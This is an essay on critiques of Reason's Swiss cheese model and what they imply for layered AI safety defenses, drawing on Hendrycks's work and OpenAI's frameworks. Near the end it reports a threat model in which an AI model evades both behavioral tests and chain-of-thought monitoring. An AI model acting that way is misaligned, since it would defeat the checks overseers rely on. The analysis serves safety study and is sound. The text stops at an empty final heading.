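# Critiques of Reason's Swiss cheese model and what they mean for layered AI safety defenses

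## The Swiss cheese model and its history

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems that have several safeguards, such as hospitals, airlines and nuclear power plants. Each safeguard is like a slice of Swiss cheese. It stops most hazards but has holes, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000. It became one of the most popular models among people who investigate and try to prevent accidents, but the safety theorists Erik Hollnagel, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson object that it is too simple and too linear. AI researchers and companies now use the model to argue for relying on several imperfect safeguards at once.

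AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry on a US government patient-safety site, lists some of the slices that help prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body: conventions for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site on first meeting the patient, and a last check of the records and the mark in the operating room. If someone mislabels a scan, the surgeon will probably notice on meeting the patient. Otherwise, the team may still catch the mistake at the last check. The patient comes to harm only if all these safeguards fail in the same case.

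The standard terms come from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors in the British Medical Journal. A layer is one safeguard. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. A hole is a weakness in a layer, and unlike the holes in real cheese, these holes keep opening, closing and moving. Reason attributed them to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a surgeon forgetting to look for the mark. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures created earlier, perhaps by years, and that lies dormant until it contributes to an accident. The decision that created it need not have been a mistake.

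Latent conditions can make errors more likely, through understaffing, fatigue or time pressure. They can also weaken a defense directly, as when a hospital buys an alarm that nobody trusts or adopts a procedure that nobody can follow. Such a defense has a hole even if everyone at the bedside does the job well. Reason described both effects in the text of his article, but the accompanying figure shows neither.

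The model builds on an older engineering idea, defense in depth, which is the use of several safeguards so that safety holds when some of them fail. The idea is central to nuclear safety, although *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner et al., 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that people have not always used or defined the term consistently. Reason applied the idea to people and organizations. He was arguing against what he called the person approach, which blames accidents on careless or forgetful individuals and responds with posters, retraining and discipline. He compared dealing with errors one by one to swatting mosquitoes, and thought it better to drain the swamp.

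### How historians know where the model came from

The fullest history is Larouzée and Le Coze's *Good and bad reasons* (2020). They collected and analyzed Reason's articles, chapters and books from several decades, and related each version of his model to the people he was meeting and the industrial work he was doing at the time. They also drew on Larouzée's conversations with Reason and John Wreathall, the nuclear engineer who worked with Reason. Larouzée had interviewed both men in 2014 for two earlier papers, *From theory to practice* and *Human Error and Defense in Depth*.

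The publications establish what Reason drew and when he published it, and anyone can check them. The account of who thought of what, and why, depends on the memories of the people involved. Reason described the key evening of 1987 in a letter written 28 years later, in 2015. Wreathall, the other witness, was a close friend. In *Professor James T. Reason C.B.E. 1938-2025*, Wreathall (2025) recalls that the two jokingly signed their emails as the television detectives Morse and Lewis until Reason died. Their story is plausible, but their agreement is weak corroboration because they were old friends.

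*James Reason*, a British Academy memoir by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), also credits Wreathall, but it is only a partial check because it cites Larouzée's own work for the conference where the two men met. The memoir adds a second influence, the sociologist Barry Turner, who had argued in the 1970s that disasters incubate for years inside organizations. In January 1987 Reason gave a seminar on everyday mental slips at Exeter, where Turner worked. In a hotel bar afterwards, Turner and his colleagues suggested to Reason that he needed organizational factors to explain his disasters. Larouzée and Le Coze also think Turner's incubation period may lie behind Reason's latent conditions, so the model probably owes more to sociology than a story about a psychologist and an engineer would suggest.

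### Pathogens, a napkin and cheese

Larouzée and Le Coze trace the model to three sources. The earliest is Reason's metaphor of "resident pathogens", which they date to 1988. Pidgeon and colleagues find it a year earlier, in an article on the Chernobyl disaster. Reason, who had studied medicine for two years before turning to psychology, compared an industrial accident to cancer or heart disease, which arises from several factors together. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) wrote that each factor is necessary for the disaster but none is sufficient alone.

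Several hypotheses followed from the metaphor. A system with more pathogens is more likely to have an accident. Complex systems can hold more pathogens, but a simple system with poor defenses is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defenses. People higher in the hierarchy can create more pathogens than those lower down. Most important for practice, an organization can look for pathogens before anything goes wrong, whereas active failures are hard to predict. Reason therefore concluded that safety managers should spend their effort on finding pathogens. He first called them latent errors or latent failures, but changed the name to latent conditions on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

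The model's layers came from John Wreathall, whom Reason had met in 1981 at a conference on human error. One evening in 1987, the two men sketched the first version of the model on a paper napkin in a pub. Reason was struggling with his book *Human Error* and wanted to work out what ought to go right before explaining what went wrong. He recalled that "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes". The planes came from the nuclear industry's practice of placing one protection behind another, for example automatic systems that act when pressure or temperature passes a threshold.

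Only one of Wreathall's five planes stood for defenses. The other four were senior decision-makers, line management, the preconditions for work (such as trained staff and sound equipment) and the productive work itself. The first drawing therefore showed a whole organization, with management at one end and safeguards at the other. This matters for the later dispute because every slice is a safeguard in the best-known versions.

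Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason said Lee got the idea from the round holes in one of Reason's published drawings.

### What each version added and dropped

Reason published the napkin model in *Human Error* in 1990. The drawing shows the planes in perspective, with the effects of management decisions passing through them toward the workplace and then the defenses. Unsafe acts have their own plane in this version. A second design from about the same time was flat and referred to "General Failure Types", a set of indicators from Tripod, a safety method that Reason and colleagues at Leiden were developing with funding from Shell.

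The more important change came in the 1993 version, which no longer required a front-line worker to make a mistake for an accident to happen. Larouzée and Le Coze point to a new arrow along the bottom of the diagram, which runs from management decisions straight to the defenses and bypasses the front-line worker. Reason added it after studying many accident reports, including those on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which showed that a catastrophe could happen without any active failure. Decisions that managers made before launch caused the Challenger crew's deaths, and nothing the crew did contributed to them.

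In 1995, Reason took the model further with a drawing in a book on aviation that he wrote with colleagues. The drawing runs from top to bottom, with one pathway for human error and another for the failure of barriers. It separates an organization's culture, which changes slowly, from the climate of a particular workplace, which can change fast. It describes an accident as a loss of control over risks, and its double-headed arrows show influence running both up and down the organization. Larouzée and Le Coze read these feedback arrows as a clear sign of systemic thinking, which explains accidents by interactions across the whole system. Reason soon abandoned the drawing. Larouzée and Le Coze do not know why, and they know of no later publication that used it.

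The next version, on the cover of Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, reduced the organization to its defenses, which now stood between hazards and losses. Reason argued for merging the planes because production and protection are often hard to tell apart, since a pilot or a train driver does both jobs. He drew a triangle of causes underneath the defenses, from unsafe acts through local working conditions to organizational factors. As in the 1993 version, latent conditions could still reach the defenses without passing through an unsafe act.

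The final version of the diagram appeared in the British Medical Journal in 2000. It showed slices of cheese, an arrow through the holes, and the words "hazards" and "losses". It dropped the triangle, and with it the path from management decisions to the defenses, and did not bring back the two-way arrows of 1995. The diagram also did not distinguish active failures from latent conditions, although the article did. Larouzée and Le Coze attribute the simplification to the audience, since Reason knew that doctors were less familiar with research on human error than people in aviation or nuclear power. They add that, as far as they know, the critics' objections all concern this last version.

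*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023), an essay in Reason's defense, shows that Reason's 1997 book contains two pictures. The elaborate one with the triangle is on page 17 and on the cover. Five pages earlier is a simpler one that already looks like slices of cheese, and Hopkins thinks it is the better known of the two for that reason. It marks some holes as active failures and others as latent conditions, but does not show where either comes from. Reason had therefore removed the organization from one version of his picture in a book for safety practitioners, three years before he wrote for doctors, so the medical audience cannot fully explain why he removed it. The date given for the model depends on which drawing one has in mind. Larouzée and Le Coze date it to 2000 and Wreathall to 1997, while Pidgeon and colleagues see its outline in Reason's 1990 book.

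### Reason's own doubts

In the 1997 book, Reason also expressed his first public reservation about his approach, writing that "the pendulum may have swung too far" in the effort to trace accidents to errors and conditions remote from them in time and place. The worry follows from his pathogen metaphor. If every organization carries pathogens, an investigator who looks hard enough will always find some, and finding them does not show that they caused the accident. Young and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2004, in a passage that Larouzée and Le Coze quote, warning that inquiries based on the model could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" even where ordinary human error was the main cause.

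Reason made a larger admission in 2006, in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents*, a report for the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol that he wrote with Pariès and with Hollnagel, one of his main critics. He conceded that, from an academic point of view, the model's weakness was that standard scientific methods could not refute it, since no "crucial experiment" could lead anyone to reject it. He added that it "was never intended to be a scientific model on that level", and that many other models, including Freud's, had the same defect.

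He was right, because an investigator can describe whatever went wrong in any accident as a hole in some layer, so no accident could count against the model. Nor does the model predict, before an accident, which holes will line up. It should therefore be judged by its usefulness. Larouzée and Le Coze defend it as a useful visual aid that people with different jobs and levels of expertise can share. Researchers can test whether people do share it.

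### What professionals see in the picture

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, ran such a test. He handed out a questionnaire at an international conference on healthcare quality in Amsterdam, put the same questions online, and collected 159 usable replies. He then kept only the 85 people who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model. They came from 31 countries, and most worked in health policy and quality management. The questionnaire showed the picture from the British Medical Journal with the words "hazards" and "losses" hidden. For each of five questions, respondents ticked as many of five statements as they thought correct. Eleven of the statements fitted Reason's model as Perneger understood it:

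| Question | Statement that fits the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| What is a slice? | A barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| | A defense that prevents an error | 61% |
| | A procedure that eases the consequences of an error | 16% |
| What is a hole? | A weakness in defenses against error | 64% |
| | An opportunity for error | 62% |
| | A latent error | 33% |
| | An unsafe act | 20% |
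| What is the arrow? | The path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| Where is an active error? | It is one of the holes | 31% |
| How can one make the system safer? | Plug a hole | 89% |
| | Add a slice | 32% |

The average score was 15.3 out of 23, or about two thirds, which Perneger compares with the 11.5 that random answers would produce. This score overstates how well respondents understood the model, because leaving a wrong statement blank counted as a correct answer. A person who ticked nothing would have scored 12. The average respondent ticked 5.3 of the eleven statements that fitted the model. People who said they were very familiar with the model did no better than those who said they were quite familiar, and experience in risk management or safety science made no difference.

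The sample was small and self-selected, and nobody had validated the questionnaire. Hiding the two labels must also have made the arrow harder to read. Reason himself may have caused some of the confusion. Perneger points out that unsafe acts were a separate slice in 1990 and had become holes by 2000. The pattern of errors is still informative. Most respondents understood that slices are barriers and holes are weaknesses, but they were confused about human error, Reason's original subject. Slightly more of them saw an active error in the alignment of the holes (33%) than in a single hole. Only a third thought of adding a layer, although the model is about having many.

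Nine in ten of the same people called the model very or quite useful. Larouzée and Le Coze attribute its success partly to its looseness, because people from different professions can share one picture while reading it in their own way. This is a plausible explanation of why the model spread, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that has to decide what to fix. Two managers may agree to plug the hole when one means the surgeon who skipped the check and the other means the schedule that left no time for it.

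## Theoretical objections to the model and the replies

Hollnagel, Dekker and Leveson argue that the Swiss cheese picture gives even careful readers a wrong idea of how accidents happen.

### Linearity and drift

Larouzée and Le Coze report that Hollnagel sorts accident models into three types. Simple linear models explain an accident as a sequence of events. Complex linear models, where he places Reason's, explain it as a combination of unsafe acts and latent conditions. Systemic models, which he prefers, explain it through causes and effects that act on each other. Dekker adds that a static picture of an organization encourages safety staff to check its parts one by one and lose sight of the whole.

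The critics' main worry is drift, a gradual movement toward danger in which every step looks normal. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a good example. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes it as a set of feedback loops. Budget cuts reduced the shuttle program's purchasing power by 40% over the preceding decade. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to fly more often. Engineers kept finding and fixing problems, so managers came to believe that the important ones had been fixed and cut safety work further. Such cuts take time to cause accidents, and every year without one made the cuts look harmless. A Swiss cheese diagram can show the weak defenses that result, but not how they became weak.

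Larouzée and Le Coze reply that Reason's model is systemic because it looks at the whole system and includes senior decision-makers. This changes the meaning of "systemic", because including managers makes a model broader without adding feedback. Influence can still run one way, from a decision at the top to a weak alarm at the bottom. The two-way arrows in Reason's 1995 version did show feedback, but the 2000 version has neither feedback nor managers. Reason also wrote that holes open, close and move, but he didn't explain what moves them, so the critics are right about drift.

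Dekker's wider objection is much weaker. He says the model expresses a "Cartesian-Newtonian" view of the world, and Hopkins rebuts this. Dekker takes Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that a large effect needs an equally large cause. Hopkins points out that the law is about forces. A trigger pushes back on the finger with equal force, but this does not determine how much harm the bullet does. Dekker also doubts the value of looking back for causes, because nobody can know enough to predict the future. Hopkins replies that an investigator does not need to predict the future, only to find something that would have prevented the accident had it been different. Finally, Dekker links the model to Descartes's separation of mind and matter, which he thinks leads people to accept human error as a full explanation. But someone using Reason's model would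 ask why an operator misread a dial, and might find that the dial was badly lit.

Hopkins wins all these exchanges, but none of them is about drift. He quotes a passage in which Dekker says that small events in normal work can "slowly degenerate into enormous disasters", but he answers only the part about Newton.

The objection that Reason's model has no feedback is more useful than the label "linear." Leveson uses "linear" for causation that runs in one direction, so that A affects B but B does not affect A. By this standard, she finds Hollnagel's theory linear too. His theory explains accidents by functional resonance, in which people's small everyday adjustments coincide and amplify each other. Hollnagel, in turn, calls Leveson's model linear.

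### Dominoes and barriers

Leveson also calls the Swiss cheese model a minor, mostly graphical variation on the domino model that H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich's five dominoes stood for a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each domino knocks over the next, and removing one stops the sequence. Leveson argues that in both models, failures follow one another in a fixed order, each is necessary and sufficient for the next, and human error gets most of the attention.

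Hopkins answers by separating two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause brings about its effect if nothing else changes, as the first domino brings down the row. Without a necessary cause, the effect would not have happened. In Reason's model, a barrier's failure is a necessary cause of an accident but not a sufficient one. If a surgeon forgets to look for the mark on the patient, the last check in the operating room will normally still catch the mistake. Heinrich himself did not think accidents worked like dominoes. Hopkins quotes him admitting that a person with faults may never act unsafely, and that an unsafe act may not lead to an accident.

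Hopkins is right, because adding a working barrier makes an accident less likely, while adding a domino to a row does not make the last one less likely to fall. The criticism about human error is out of date, since Reason's drawings from 1993 onward allowed for accidents without any unsafe act. Larouzée and Le Coze point out that Leveson, in a 2011 article, mistakenly described the unsafe act as the final event in the model, when the final event is the accident.

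### Accidents in which no component fails

Leveson makes a better case about accidents in which every component does what it was designed to do. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines failure in engineering as a component not performing its intended function, which its requirements set out. If the requirements are wrong or incomplete, every component can meet them and the system can still have an accident, which she calls a component interaction accident.

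Her alternative to Reason's model is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a control problem. A thermostat, for example, controls temperature by measuring it, comparing it with a setting, and turning the heat on or off. In STAMP the controllers can be software, people, companies or regulators, and they enforce safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Higher controllers set rules for lower ones and receive reports from them. Every controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. An accident happens when the controllers do not enforce a constraint, for example because one of them has a wrong process model.

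Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement made the touchdown sensors send a brief false signal. Engineers knew that the sensors did this, but the software treated the signal as a landing. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software began using the sensor data at a height of 40 meters, which would have shut down the engines at once and dropped the lander onto the surface at about 22 meters per second. In STAMP's terms, the constraint was that the engines must run until landing, and the controller was the software, which had a wrong process model. Leveson writes that the legs and the software both worked as specified, and that the designers had not considered how they would interact.

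The cause of the lander's loss is only probable, because it never made contact after its descent. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* reports that, after extensive tests, the panel considered the false signals the most probable cause, but it listed others, including loss of control and a bad landing site. The claim that no component failed is also debatable. Leveson says the software engineers were told that such signals would indicate a landing, but Dr. Dobb's reports that the software was required to ignore false signals, although the requirement did not describe them. If Dr. Dobb's is right, the software did not meet one of its requirements, so it failed by Leveson's own definition.

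A defender of Reason could go further and describe the whole loss in his terms, with the vague requirement as a latent condition and testing as a layer with holes. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) supports this reading. It records that the test plans did not require anyone to check that the software could cope with brief false signals, and that engineers did not repeat the full leg test after correcting the wiring. Neither published defense makes this argument. Hopkins rebuts five of Leveson's claims, but not the one about component interaction, and Larouzée and Le Coze do not discuss component interaction either.

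The argument works as a description after the crash, but it would have been less useful before launch. Engineers looking for a hole in each part would have found legs and sensors behaving normally and software that matched its written specification. Engineers using STAMP would have asked what could make the software register a landing too early, which leads toward the false signal. Leveson therefore has the stronger case, but her advantage is only practical. STAMP is as hard to refute as Reason's model, because an analyst can describe any accident as a constraint that nobody enforced, just as an analyst can always find a hole.

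### Barriers that fail together

Leveson also objects that the model treats the slices as independent, so that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. She thinks this is almost never true of real systems, and gives the Bhopal disaster as an example. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in India released methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that reacts violently with water. By conservative estimates, 2,000 people died.

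The plant had many safeguards, but demand for the chemical had fallen since 1981 and the company was pressing local managers to reduce losses. The managers turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. Because the tanks were now at nearly 20°C, they also raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C. They halved the maintenance and operating staff. The scrubber, which should have neutralized escaping gas, and the flare tower, which should have burned it, were both out of service for lack of maintenance. The cuts also eliminated the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe washing that was blamed for letting water into the tank. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for one shared reason. Leveson notes that anyone who had multiplied together the failure probabilities of the separate devices would have concluded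 that such an accident was practically impossible.

Larouzée and Le Coze quote her point about independence but do not answer it. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that sometimes the collapse of one brings down the rest, but he adds that "this is not the fault of the model".

He is right about the model as Reason described it in words. An accident needs a hole in every layer, whether or not the holes have a common origin. Independence is assumed only when someone calculates risk by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, which Reason's model does not require. His concept of latent conditions even fits Bhopal well, since one decision by senior managers can open holes in many layers. The 2000 drawing is harder to defend because it shows separate slices with scattered holes and nothing connecting them, so a reader can easily suppose that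 only bad luck lines the holes up. Leveson's objection therefore applies to Reason's best-known drawing and to any risk estimate that takes independence for granted, but not to his theory.

Bhopal also exposes a weakness in Hopkins's own account. He writes that if any one barrier had worked as intended, the accident would not have happened, but this holds only if that barrier could have stopped the hazard by itself. The scrubber at Bhopal could handle only small quantities of gas at fairly low pressure, and the gas escaped at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber was built for. The water curtain, meant to knock down any remaining gas, reached 40 to 50 feet, while the gas left the stack at 108 feet. Both could have worked as designed and people would still have died.

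### A picture without instructions

Other critics accept Reason's general idea but find it too vague to use. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who study human error in aviation, complained that the drawing does not define what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Larouzée and Le Coze consider this looseness a strength because it lets different professions share the drawing. They quote the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that what is simple is always wrong and what is not simple is unusable. Their reply is a good reason to use the drawing in a meeting, but it does not help an investigator decide what evidence to collect.

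In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) give the better answer that others have since developed methods for applying the model. Wiegmann and Shappell were right that the diagram lacked instructions, but they also showed that this fault could be fixed when they developed one of those methods, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System.

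### The critics' motives and targets

Larouzée and Le Coze also ask why the model attracts so much criticism. They suggest that researchers make their reputations by challenging established authors, and that consultants have an interest in replacing a popular product with their own. Hopkins, in a volume honoring Reason, similarly suggests that newcomers attack a field's leading figures to establish their credentials.

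Reason had the same commercial incentives as Leveson. Larouzée and Le Coze report that he and Wreathall founded a consulting company in the early 1990s that worked for British Airways, British Petroleum and the US nuclear regulator, and that Reason remained a part-time employee until 2012. If commercial interest counts against Leveson's arguments, it counts equally against Reason's. It is better to disregard it in both cases, because a consultant's income does not affect whether the barriers at Bhopal were independent.

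Their claim that the critics address only the 2000 version also looks doubtful. Leveson dates the model to 1990, and Hopkins says she had read Reason's 1997 book. Leveson's complaint about unsafe acts fits the 1990 drawing, which gives them their own plane, better than the 2000 drawing, which leaves them out. A fairer claim is that the critics overlook what Reason added in 1993 and 1995.

### A test on a train derailment

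Underwood and Waterson compared the two sides in practice by analyzing one accident with methods from each. On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at Grayrigg in northwest England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. The train had run over a faulty set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The bars holding the rails in position had come loose or broken. A local track manager had volunteered to inspect the points five days earlier but forgot, and the records wrongly showed that he had done it. Network Rail, which manages the British track, did not fully understand what maintenance such points needed.

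The researchers compared STAMP, AcciMap and the investigation model of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The ATSB adapted its model from Reason's and has used it since 2002. AcciMap, designed by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, charts decisions and their consequences at every level from government down to the accident site. Underwood did the ATSB and STAMP analyses, and Waterson did the AcciMap analysis. Both worked from the official accident report, then reviewed each other's analyses and settled disagreements by discussion.

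| | ATSB model | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst records | Events, local conditions and weak controls | Decisions, actions and their consequences | Controllers, their duties, their feedback and the reasons for unsafe decisions |
| Main weakness | Says little about the system's structure or missing feedback to managers | Same as the ATSB model | Spreads the findings over several documents |
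| Reliability, as the researchers judged it | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Time needed | About half that of STAMP | About half that of STAMP | About double that of the others |

Underwood and Waterson concluded that all three methods take a systems approach, STAMP most explicitly, and that the Swiss cheese model remains viable. They thought the ATSB model might suit working investigators, who have little time, and STAMP might suit researchers. The ATSB chart also traced many of the weak controls to Network Rail's approach to managing maintenance. A method based on Reason's model can therefore reveal a common cause, which supports Hopkins's view that the model does not require independent barriers.

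The study is weaker evidence for the original picture, because the ATSB had changed Reason's model considerably and based the layout of its chart on AcciMap. The researchers also added a level for the regulator that is not in the official format. The ratings were the opinions of two people about one accident. All three analyses relied on facts that the official investigators had collected, so the study could not show whether a different method would have led the investigators to look for different facts.

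The Grayrigg case also could not test the critics' two best objections, that accidents can happen without a component failing and that organizations can drift toward accidents. It could not test the first because the bars at Grayrigg broke. On the second, Network Rail had changed its organization considerably since 2002, but the official report contained too little history for the STAMP analysis to establish whether those changes had made an accident more likely.

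## How AI safety documents use the model

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has recommended the Swiss cheese model to AI developers and also repeated the critics' main objections to it. OpenAI uses the older term "defense in depth". The safety documents show which safeguards their authors recommend or promise, but they are not evidence that the safeguards work.

### The 2023 figure

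Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers into malicious use, competition between developers, organizational risks, and AI systems that escape human control. They place the Swiss cheese model under organizational risks, in a chapter that opens with the Challenger disaster. They suggest five layers:

- safety culture, meaning how seriously the people in an organization take safety
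- red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses
- anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behavior or patterns of use
- information security, which protects the model from theft
- transparency, which means making the system's inner workings understandable

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each layer's strengths make up for the weaknesses of the others, so the overall risk is low. They call for diverse measures, which partly answers Leveson's objection about independence, because safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to share a flaw. But diversity does not protect against a shared cause, as at Bhopal, where the same cost-cutting disabled three quite different safeguards. The passage on the model does not mention shared causes, though the phrase "correlated failures" appears earlier in the chapter, in advice to think like an attacker.

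Safety culture does not belong among the figure's five layers. The caption describes the layers as technical factors, and safety culture is not technical. Safety culture also does not stop hazards by itself, as an anomaly detector can. It affects how well the other four layers work. A company that cares little about safety will probably hire weak red teams and ignore its own alarms. In Reason's terms, a poor safety culture is a latent condition that can open holes in every other slice.

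Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a short story in the same chapter. A company hires a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the safeguards against misuse are too weak for a more capable model, but the other executives disagree. A hacker then uses the new model to attack a bank's network and fails, but gets further than anyone had before. The company fixes that one weakness, and the executives treat the failed attack as proof that their procedures work. The officer resigns, a more agreeable successor approves the next model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story shows the same kind of drift that Leveson describes in the Columbia accident.

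The chapter's recommendations also cover management, which the figure leaves out. They include a chief risk officer, an audit team that reports directly to the board, incident response plans, and evidence of safety before training begins. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend loose coupling, which means separating a system's parts so that a fault in one does not spread to the rest. They explain in a footnote that they used imagery and a simplified style for a wide audience.

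### The same authors' criticism of the model

Two of the three authors had rejected linear explanations a year earlier, in a paper on existential risks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that older methods of analysis miss feedback loops and indirect causes because they look for a "root cause" that sets off a sequence of events. The indirect causes they list include the cost of safety features, the staff and computing power available to safety teams, leaders' judgment, and competitive pressure. They also include a diagram of a control structure, the kind of structure on which Leveson's STAMP relies.

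Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend defense in depth in the same pages. They suggest that four areas of research can provide it: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring, alignment (making AI systems less hazardous in themselves) and systemic safety (reducing risks from the wider society and its institutions). Defense in depth is advice about what to build, so recommending it doesn't commit them to linear causality, which is a theory of how accidents happen. An engineer can install several safeguards and then use STAMP to study how they might interact.

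In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks faults the Swiss cheese model, along with bow tie diagrams and fault trees. Bow tie diagrams separate measures that prevent an accident from measures that limit its harm, and fault trees work backward from an accident to its possible causes. He reports that safety engineers largely consider these approaches "overly simplistic and outdated", and gives three reasons: accidents can happen without any component failing, causes can form loops, and broad conditions can matter more than specific events. A review question on the book's website, in *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, covers the same three points.

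The textbook's example of an accident without a failed component, the Mars Polar Lander, is as debatable as it was in Leveson's book. Its example of a feedback loop is better because it comes from AI. A system ranks advertisements by counting clicks, but an advertisement at the top of the list gets more clicks because of its position. If the system underestimates this effect, the extra clicks may keep a poor advertisement in first place. The counting and the ranking both work as designed, so an engineer looking for a hole in either would find none.

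Hendrycks's third argument is unfair to Reason. He illustrates it with a crowded event where people keep spilling drinks, and points out that a bigger venue would help more than asking guests to be careful. Reason would have agreed, since overcrowding is a latent condition and asking people to be careful is the person approach he attacked. Hendrycks is criticizing a simplified version of the Swiss cheese model, since the textbook describes slices and holes but not latent conditions.

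### Ninety percent per layer

Before criticizing the model, Hendrycks uses it to estimate risk. He thinks it is often reasonable to assume that each new layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk. He measures the result in "nines of reliability", which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four.

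His example has three layers. Extra training teaches the AI to refuse harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" makes it less likely to harm people while pursuing its objective, and "AI watchdogs" look for bad behavior after release. Each layer works nine times out of ten. If 1,000 harmful requests arrive, the first layer lets 100 through, the second lets 10 of those through, and the third lets 1 through.

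The result is correct only if each layer stops 90% of the cases that get past the earlier layers. Testing each layer separately cannot establish this. Leveson's objection about independence applies here. Suppose a disguise that fools one layer often fools the next, so that the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them. Then 100 requests pass the first layer, 50 pass the second and 25 pass the third. Each layer could still stop 90% of all harmful requests when tested alone, but 25 times as many would get through all three.

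The three layers also guard against partly different hazards. If an AI system harms people while pursuing an innocent request, it has nothing to refuse, so the first layer gives no protection and only two remain. Adding safeguards against different hazards covers more hazards without adding protection against each one, so a count of layers does not show how many guard against a particular hazard.

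Hendrycks warns in the textbook that layers can interact, as when a person who avoids infection by avoiding other people ends up with a weaker immune system. A careful operator may also become less careful if they believe a machine has taken over part of the job. In both cases, adding one safeguard weakens another, but Hendrycks does not adjust the 90% figure for this.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have therefore accepted the objections about feedback, drift and accidents in which no component fails. The textbook presents STAMP and Dekker's theory of drift as better alternatives. The objection about independence still applies to the 2023 figure, and more strongly to the textbook's estimate, because that estimate puts a number on the combined layers.

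### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives managers a large role. It sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the model also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This makes clear who is responsible, but one decision by the leadership could weaken several safeguards at once.

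On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the earlier one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not name the Swiss cheese model, but it describes "layered controls" for the security of networks, devices and staff. OpenAI applies the word "independent" to outside experts and assessments but not to the layers. It promises to judge how much risk remains before deploying a model, but does not explain how it combines several safeguards into one judgment. The document does not show OpenAI multiplying probabilities as the textbook does, or how OpenAI allows for shared failures.

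The framework does describe one possible shared cause, although OpenAI does not call it that. It sorts models into tiers by the risk that people could lose control of them. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, and can also evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testing and monitoring are separate layers, but this one ability would open holes in both. Reason's model has no equivalent, because the hazards in industrial accidents, such as the gas at Bhopal, do not try to evade the defenses.

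OpenAI promises to investigate the "root cause" of incidents, make longer-term fixes and, if needed, hold a retrospective. It also promises to review the framework at least once a year. Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize the phrase "root cause", but the wording matters little, since an investigator can trace a root cause to a management decision as easily as to a software bug. More importantly, OpenAI does not promise to check whether the cause of one layer's failure has also weakened other layers.

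AI developers commonly make promises about management and updating. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies and lists conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and periodic revision among their shared elements. METR describes these as commitments and intentions, and adds that each company's policy is different.

| | Idea | Layers named | Shared failures | Management and feedback |
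|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) | Defense in depth | Four areas of research | Hazards are not independent | Central to the argument |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Swiss cheese model | Safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security, transparency | Not in the passage on the model | In the recommendations, not in the figure |
| Hendrycks (textbook) | Swiss cheese model, later criticized | Extra training, artificial conscience, AI watchdogs (one example) | Warns that layers interact, but assumes each removes 90% of remaining risk | Covered through STAMP and drift |
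| OpenAI (May 2026) | "Layered controls" | Network, device and staff security | Describes models that could evade several checks | Advisory group, board oversight, incident reviews |

### The pauses of 2026

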